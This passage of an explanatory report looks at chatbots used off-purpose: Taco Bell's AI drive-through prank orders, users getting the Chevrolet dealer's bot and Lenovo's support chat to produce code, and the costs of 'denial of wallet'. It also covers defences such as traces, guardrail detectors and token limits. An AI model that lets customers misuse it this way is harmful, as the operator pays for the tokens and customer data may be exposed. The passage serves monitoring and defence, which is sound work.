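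Verma also gave the models requests that matched none of the available functions. Qwen correctly made no call 91.5% of the time, Llama 79.0% and Mistral 46.0%. This matters for off-purpose requests because if a user asks a bot for Python, placing an unwanted order is worse than writing the code.

These are small, older models, but stronger ones also fill in wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from a supplied text into a schema. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, fitted the schema 99.3% of the time and got 79.8% of the individual values right, but only 46.9% of its responses were correct in every field.

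The scoring is strict enough to mark "United States" wrong when the expected answer is "American", so the models were somewhat better than these figures suggest. But the gap between valid form and correct content is too large for strict scoring alone to explain convincingly. The model ranked sixth belongs to the researchers' own company.

The best-known absurd order is the one for 18,000 cups of water at a Taco Bell drive-through with an AI order-taker, which went viral in 2025. Accounts of what happened differ:

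- The Express Tribune's *Taco Bell puts AI drive-thru on hold after getting trolled* (2025) reports that the order crashed the system.
- Stone (2025), in *How Taco Bell’s AI Drive-Thru Became a Viral Sensation*, lists it among the prank orders that the system processed.
- IBTimes UK's *Taco Bell is Using AI to Take Your Order at Drive-thru's* says the customer placed it to get past the AI and speak to a person.

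The customer's motive in the third account fits either of the other accounts, but it is still unclear whether the system accepted the order or failed. United Nations University's *When AI Takes Your Order* concludes that companies should launch chatbots with a narrow scope. That is generally sensible, but ordering water at a drive-through is well within scope, and this order was absurd only because of its size.

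A maximum quantity of 20 rules out an order for 18,000 cups of water, but constrained decoding could turn it into a different order. The model might write "18", be blocked by the grammar from adding more digits, and order 18 cups. Geng and colleagues give a similar hypothetical example, in which a model about to write "89,000" can't use the comma and writes "890000" instead. A developer could avoid this by letting the schema accept any whole number and having ordinary software reject large ones, so that the customer gets an explanation instead of the wrong order.

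The chain needs software rules even if it uses a schema. Like a per-call refund limit, a schema can't cap the total across calls, so a customer could add 20 cups of water 20 times. The software has to limit the whole basket and check whose order it is, and it might send any order above 50 items to a member of staff.

The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion* reports that Taco Bell still uses the technology, which now runs in more than 890 restaurants. In tests by mystery shoppers, employees had to step in on 30% of orders at Taco Bell, compared with 3% at Bojangles, which uses a different supplier. So staff still seem to be an important check on the system's mistakes.

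### Whether format limits make models reason worse

Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether requiring a format makes a model's answers worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found large drops in accuracy on reasoning tasks. On grade-school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in ordinary text and 49.3% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. But JSON mode improved results on some classification tasks, perhaps because it narrowed the possible answers.

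Part of the drop in performance came from the order of the fields. On one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning every time. Because a model generates text in order, the reasoning came too late to affect the answer.

Will Kurt replied the same year that poor prompts and badly designed schemas had caused the losses. Geng and colleagues then used Kurt's prompts with Llama 3.1 8B on three of the same kinds of task. Constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained output with all four open-source systems, and raised the maths score from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%. They published their benchmark through the Guidance project, whose own system ranked first, but the other three systems also showed no loss.

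*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. Across six open-weight models, asking lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcement lowered them by 1.6. Most of the newer commercial models scored no lower with JSON. Letting a model reason freely first and format the answer afterwards recovered most of the loss.

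In Verma's test, by contrast, asking three open models for JSON changed their maths scores only slightly, and two of them improved. Enforcing a grammar then lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 1.2 points, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 80.5% to 55.2%. The same Llama model improved under constraint in Geng and colleagues' test. The two studies used different software versions and prompts, so the large loss probably depends on the setup and isn't a fixed property of the model or the method.

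Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a proof that helps reconcile these results. Suppose the model has finished reasoning and the schema allows the correct answer. At each step, constrained decoding divides the probability of the correct token by the total probability of the allowed tokens. That total is never more than 1, so the correct answer cannot become less likely. In the earlier example, "other" was the correct action, and its probability rose from 0.25 to 0.625.

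The proof fails if the schema excludes the correct answer, as it would if the developer had left out "other". It also doesn't cover reasoning the model must write inside the constrained format, where constraints can raise or lower accuracy. In tests on open models, Nguyen and colleagues found that constraints maintained or improved accuracy when the prompt and expected format stayed the same.

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that how much accuracy a model loses when it must follow an output format depends on how close the task is to the model's limits. On hard maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without a detailed JSON format, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% with the format. Much of Haiku's loss came from answers that ran out of tokens. When Haiku reasoned first and formatted afterwards, it scored 82.0%.

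Fan's most relevant result for a bot with tools is that GPT-4o mini's score fell from 60% to 10% when it had to answer through a function call. It wrote no reasoning before the call. When it could choose whether to call the function, it usually didn't, and scored 57%. Both results come from one old model on competition maths, but they are a good reason not to force a call on every turn.

Taking a burger order is much closer to classification than to competition maths, so a format constraint probably does little harm to the burger bot's accuracy and may help it. The chain can let the model think before it fills in the order. With Claude, this thinking should happen outside the schema. Anthropic warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may cause a refusal, and the grammar doesn't apply to the model's separate thinking. The chain could then run a few hundred past orders with and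 without the constraint and count how many are correct each way.

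## What logs and monitoring would show

The burger chain can rerun past orders only if it recorded them. The usual record is a trace, which lists one session's messages, model calls, tool calls and results in order. An operator can also use traces to see whether its bot has been writing code, how much that cost and whether any of the code ran. The hard part is finding those sessions, because nearly every trace will show someone ordering food.

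### What a trace contains

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives developers a common format for recording what their software does. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes three kinds of span in an agent's trace: `invoke_agent` for the whole response to a request, `chat` for each model call within it, and `execute_tool` for each tool call. The order for two cheeseburgers and the later request for a sorting script would look roughly like this:

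```text
invoke_agent     (two cheeseburgers)
  chat           finish reason: tool_calls
  execute_tool   find_restaurant
  chat           finish reason: tool_calls
  execute_tool   add_item
  chat           finish reason: stop
invoke_agent     (sorting script)
  chat           finish reason: stop
```

The finish reason records why the model stopped writing. The request for a script led to one model call and no tool calls, as would an ordinary question about ketchup, so telling them apart requires more detail. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields for most of that detail, and other records can supply the rest.

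| Record | Where to find it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | `gen_ai.input.messages` and `gen_ai.output.messages` | Code in a reply, or active markup in a stored chat |
| Model version | `gen_ai.response.model` | A change in behaviour after a switch of model |
| Prompt version | A field the chain adds itself | A change in behaviour after an edit to the system prompt |
| Tokens | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Unusually long replies or sessions |
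| Tool calls and arguments | `execute_tool` spans | A long session with no tool call, or repeated refund requests |
| Code runs | The server's process records, or a span the developer adds | An interpreter starting where nobody expects one |
| Network requests | Ordinary web request spans | Data going to an unfamiliar server |
| Errors | `error.type` | Tools or generated programs that keep failing |

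Automatic recording may miss tool calls because tools often run in the application's own code, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans for them by hand. If the chain forgot to do this for its refund tool, the records of a session full of refunds would show no tool calls. The burger application also manages its own conversation history, so its developer may have to add the identifier that links the messages in a conversation.

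An interpreter can be harder to spot than the table suggests. If the application starts Python as a separate program, the server's process records will show it. But an application written in Python can run the model's code without starting a separate program. In that case, the developer has to record each use of the function that runs code, or look for side effects such as new files and unexpected network connections.

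The format is also still changing. TrueFoundry, a company that sells software for running AI systems, says that OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions into a separate repository with version 1.42.0 of its core conventions, and that work on standardising them continues. An alert that searches for an old field name may stop going off after an update, so the chain should test its alerts with a harmless off-purpose request whenever it updates its recording software.

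### The privacy of stored chats

Customers tell a food bot their addresses, their allergies and sometimes how ill they felt after a meal. OpenTelemetry warns that messages, tool arguments and tool results may contain sensitive information. Under its conventions, recording software should omit messages and system prompts unless the developer opts in. The OpenTelemetry library for OpenAI's models, which the database company Greptime (2026) considers the most mature of its kind, also requires developers to turn on message capture.

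A default trace contains details such as model names, token counts and durations, but not the text of the conversation. The chain could use it to find a long session with no tool call, but not to find code in a reply or markup in a stored chat.

OpenTelemetry suggests putting the text in the trace only where the volume is manageable and privacy rules allow it, for example in testing before launch. For live systems that handle sensitive data, it recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting a reference to it in the trace. An engineer investigating a slow reply can then see the timings without access to the customer's chat.

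The chain could store even less by checking each reply for code and active markup as the bot sends it, and recording only the result. But then nobody could check later whether a flagged reply had been flagged correctly. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the text of flagged sessions for a few weeks and delete the rest sooner.

Busy systems often keep only a random sample of traces to save money, which can miss rare events. A system that keeps one trace in ten and is misused ten times a day would keep a trace of about one of those cases. OpenTelemetry recommends that software that stores messages separately run whether or not the system keeps the trace.

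### Fullpath's alert and logs

Fullpath, which supplied the Chevrolet dealership's bot, gave one of the few public accounts of how a company noticed this kind of misuse. Business Insider reports that on a Sunday in December 2023, Fullpath's chief executive, Horwitz, got an automated Slack alert about unusual traffic on a client's website. Moments later, an employee shared a post about people pranking the bot. Fullpath shut down the bot on that site, and Horwitz later said the logs showed users "at it for hours".

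The alert worked because the prank had gone viral. Fullpath told The Autopian that its bot served tens of thousands of shoppers a day, and Horwitz estimated that several hundred dealers used it. An average dealer might therefore have had around a hundred shoppers a day, so more than 3,000 attempts in one weekend stood out.

However, Chris White had gotten his Python script the day before. Business Insider mentions no alert that day, and one extra conversation would hardly have changed the dealer's traffic. Fullpath learned of the problem only after strangers had copied White's screenshots and joined in.

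A user who makes few requests would be just as hard to notice at the burger chain. Suppose the bot normally handles between 900 and 1,100 sessions a day, and an alert goes off at 1,500. Someone who opens ten sessions to ask for ten scripts raises the total by about 1%, well within normal variation. An alert set low enough to catch that person would also go off every busy Saturday. Session counts are even less useful for detecting the more serious flaws, since storing the script in Lenovo's support chats took only one message.

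To find a quiet user, the chain has to look at individual sessions. It could flag sessions that use many tokens without calling a tool, or in which the bot's reply contains code. Fullpath's logs allowed this kind of check after the event. Fullpath also released an update that it said would identify and automatically ban pranksters, but the statement does not include how many it caught or how many genuine shoppers it banned.

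### What off-purpose use costs

The best-known estimates of token use come from Nik Kale, a member of the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, in CIO.com's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot*. Kale estimated that an ordinary support session uses 200 to 300 tokens and a request for a short program uses more than 2,000. He also suggested that 5% of a bot's traffic might be misuse. The article cites no measurements for any of these figures.

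Taking 250 tokens for an ordinary session and 2,000 for an off-purpose one, 1,000 sessions would use:

| Type of session | Sessions | Tokens each | Total tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 950 | 250 | 237,500 | 70% |
| Off-purpose | 50 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 337.5 on average | 337,500 | 100% |

If all 1,000 sessions had been ordinary, they would have used 250,000 tokens, so the misuse raises the total by 35%. This calculation is consistent with an estimate from Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, who told CIO.com that 5% to 8% of traffic could account for a quarter or more of the spending. Gogia expects the cost to drift up gradually instead of spiking. In this example, the misuse raises the average session from 250 tokens to 337.5 but leaves the median at 250, so monitoring only the median would miss it.

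The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If only one session in 1,000 is off-purpose, the total rises by just 0.7%. Kale's figures also seem to leave out the system prompt and tool definitions, which the application sends with every model call. If these added 1,500 tokens to every session, 5% misuse would raise the total by only 5%. The cost could rise by more than the token total, however, because providers usually charge several times more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads, and a script consists mostly of tokens the model writes.

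Kale thinks misuse on this scale would "blow a material hole" in a company's AI budget. Nader Henein, a Gartner analyst, doubts it, because most large organisations either pay a flat rate or run their own models. Either arrangement protects a company from a surprise bill, but a company that runs its own models still needs enough hardware for the extra work, and a supplier may charge more when a flat-rate contract comes up for renewal.

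Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group questions whether many people would bother using support bots to generate code, since they can use ChatGPT for free. Kale replies that free chatbots soon limit complex requests, while many support bots have no limit. Both arguments are plausible, and only measuring the rate of misuse could show which is right.

An opinion column, *This problem might not need a solution* (2026), argues that companies may do best to ignore freeloaders and concentrate on serving customers. The argument is strong for small bots. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the misuse in the table costs 88 cents per 1,000 sessions. For a chain with 1,000 sessions a day, that is about $320 a year, less than the staff time needed to address it would cost. At a million sessions a day, it is about $320,000 a year, which is worth some effort to prevent.

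OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers applications that let users run excessive and uncontrolled model requests. One of its examples is "denial of wallet", in which an attacker exploits pay-per-use pricing to run up the operator's bill. A customer who wants one script isn't doing this, but a person who automates thousands of requests could be, even if every reply stays on the application's intended topic.

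The risk rose from tenth to sixth place in OWASP's 2026 list. Invicti explains that the new entry focuses on cost asymmetry, where an attacker can trigger expensive computation while spending almost nothing. Models that reason at length and bots that chain several tools together make this worse, because a single message can trigger a lot of computation. OWASP therefore no longer considers request limits enough and calls for spending caps and token-based controls.

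### How many alerts would be right

Suppose the chain builds a detector that catches 95% of off-purpose sessions and wrongly flags only 2% of normal ones. Whether staff can trust its alerts depends on how common misuse is. If p is the share of sessions that are misuse, r the share of misuse the detector catches, and f the share of normal sessions it wrongly flags, then:

share of alerts that are right = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

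For 10,000 sessions, this gives:

| | Misuse in 5% of sessions | Misuse in 0.1% of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Off-purpose sessions | 500 | 10 |
| Correct alerts | 475 | 9.5 |
| Normal sessions | 9,500 | 9,990 |
| False alerts | 190 | About 200 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 71% | 4.5% |

The detector performs equally well in both columns. In the second, normal sessions outnumber off-purpose ones by 999 to one, so wrongly flagging even 2% of normal sessions produces about 21 false alerts for every correct one. For half the alerts to be correct at that level of misuse, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of normal sessions.

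Checking every message separately makes false alerts more common. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of normal messages and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of normal ten-message sessions. The errors probably cluster in some conversations, which would lower that figure. Even so, a vendor's error rate per message is a poor guide to how many customers false alerts will affect.

### Measured results

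Few published results show how well companies detect misuse of bots that real customers use. Most results from 2025 and 2026 come from prepared test sets.

The most relevant work is *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), from Uber, which describes a system that checks both the user's request and the bot's reply against descriptions of what the bot should and shouldn't handle. On the researchers' own benchmark, it detected 93.5% of out-of-domain interactions, compared with 57.3% for a generic guardrail that also used a language model. Its false-approval rate was 4.7%, compared with 25.0% for the generic guardrail. The generic guardrail was right 85.7% of the time overall, so it handled out-of-domain interactions much worse than its overall accuracy suggests.

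Uber now runs the system in production, and Pal and colleagues describe its rates of false blocks and false approvals there as very low. Such rates are hard to measure on live traffic because a log records how many requests the system blocked but not how many of those it should have allowed. Somebody has to read a sample of both blocked and approved requests to estimate the rates. The evaluated guardrails don't inspect what happens between the request and the reply, so an operator would still need traces to find a misused tool or an unexpected interpreter.

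Results on other test sets vary widely. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) compares three guardrails on the same 238 harmless messages and reports that they wrongly flagged 0.42%, 5.88% and 35.71% of them. The paper's own system had the lowest rate, but with only one message wrongly flagged, its true error rate could plausibly be above 2%. If 0.1% of messages were misuse, even an error rate of 0.42% would produce about four false alerts for every correct one.

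*Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports that its guardrail caught 68.8% of violations and that 73.3% of the guardrail's blocks were correct. Both figures come from a deliberately difficult test set, and according to the paper, nobody has measured the guardrail on representative traffic. The share of correct blocks would probably fall sharply if violations were much rarer among real customers than in the test set.

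### Responses and their cost to customers

The chain can respond to suspected misuse in several ways, and each has a cost for people who only want to order food.

| Response | Effect on misuse | Cost to genuine customers |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the length of a reply | Limits the cost of each answer | Cuts off long but reasonable answers |
| Rate limit or token allowance | Limits heavy use by one person | Slows down people who write a lot or share a connection |
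| Ending the session | Stops the conversation at once | Loses the order if the alert was wrong |
| Human review | Avoids acting on a false alert | Takes time and lets staff read a private chat |

The restaurant example in *This problem might not need a solution* shows the problem with caps. A customer who has booked a table for 12 pastes in the dietary restrictions of seven guests and asks the bot to check every ingredient on the menu. The request may use more tokens than a Python script, but it is the sort of question a restaurant would want its bot to answer.

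A token allowance handles this better than a strict cap on each reply. tianpan.co's *Free Tier Abuse Economics* (2026), an engineer's blog post, recommends limits that permit short bursts but set a daily ceiling for each account. The burger chain might start each customer with 10,000 tokens and add 500 a minute, up to a ceiling of 50,000 a day. The person booking for 12 could use 6,000 tokens at once, while someone using the bot as a coding assistant all afternoon would soon have to wait. The post also suggests counting each output token as several input tokens, so that the allowance reflects the cost.

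The chain can easily apply a token limit to each person when customers log in, but many people order without an account. If it counts tokens by IP address instead, everyone in an office or student residence may share one allowance. Requiring a login would solve this but put off some customers.

The chain also needs software that can enforce the limit. Microsoft's comparison of five tools shows that four can stop requests that exceed a budget, while the fifth, Langfuse, only monitors usage. An alert from such a tool is useful only if someone acts on it, and by then an automated attack may have run up most of the bill.

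Ending a session is the harshest automatic response, so it calls for strong evidence or a good alternative for the customer. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a customer service agent that can end an automated chat and direct the customer to a specialist team by phone. The burger bot could offer the ordinary menu page when it ends a chat, so a wrongly flagged customer could still order. The customer service agent also blocks all messages that aren't in English, which simplifies its checks but shuts out genuine customers who write in another language.

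Before blocking anyone, the chain can run its detector in what Pal and colleagues call shadow mode, where it observes live traffic without enforcing its decisions. Staff can then read a sample of the sessions the detector would have blocked and count the mistakes. This takes some time, but no customer loses an order because of a wrong decision while the chain is still adjusting the detector.

Reviewing every alert would be a poor use of staff time if free scripts were the only problem. At 0.1% misuse, the detector produces about 209 alerts per 10,000 sessions, which would take staff seven hours to check at two minutes each. They would find nine or ten off-purpose sessions, which together wasted less than 20 cents' worth of tokens at the assumed price. A token allowance would limit this loss without anyone reading a chat.

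Human review makes more sense for active markup in a stored chat or an interpreter starting on the ordering server. Both should be very rare in normal use, so they would produce few false alerts, and either could mean someone has gained access to customers' data. If Python starts on a server that should never run it, an engineer should investigate immediately, even though the cause may be a colleague's maintenance script.
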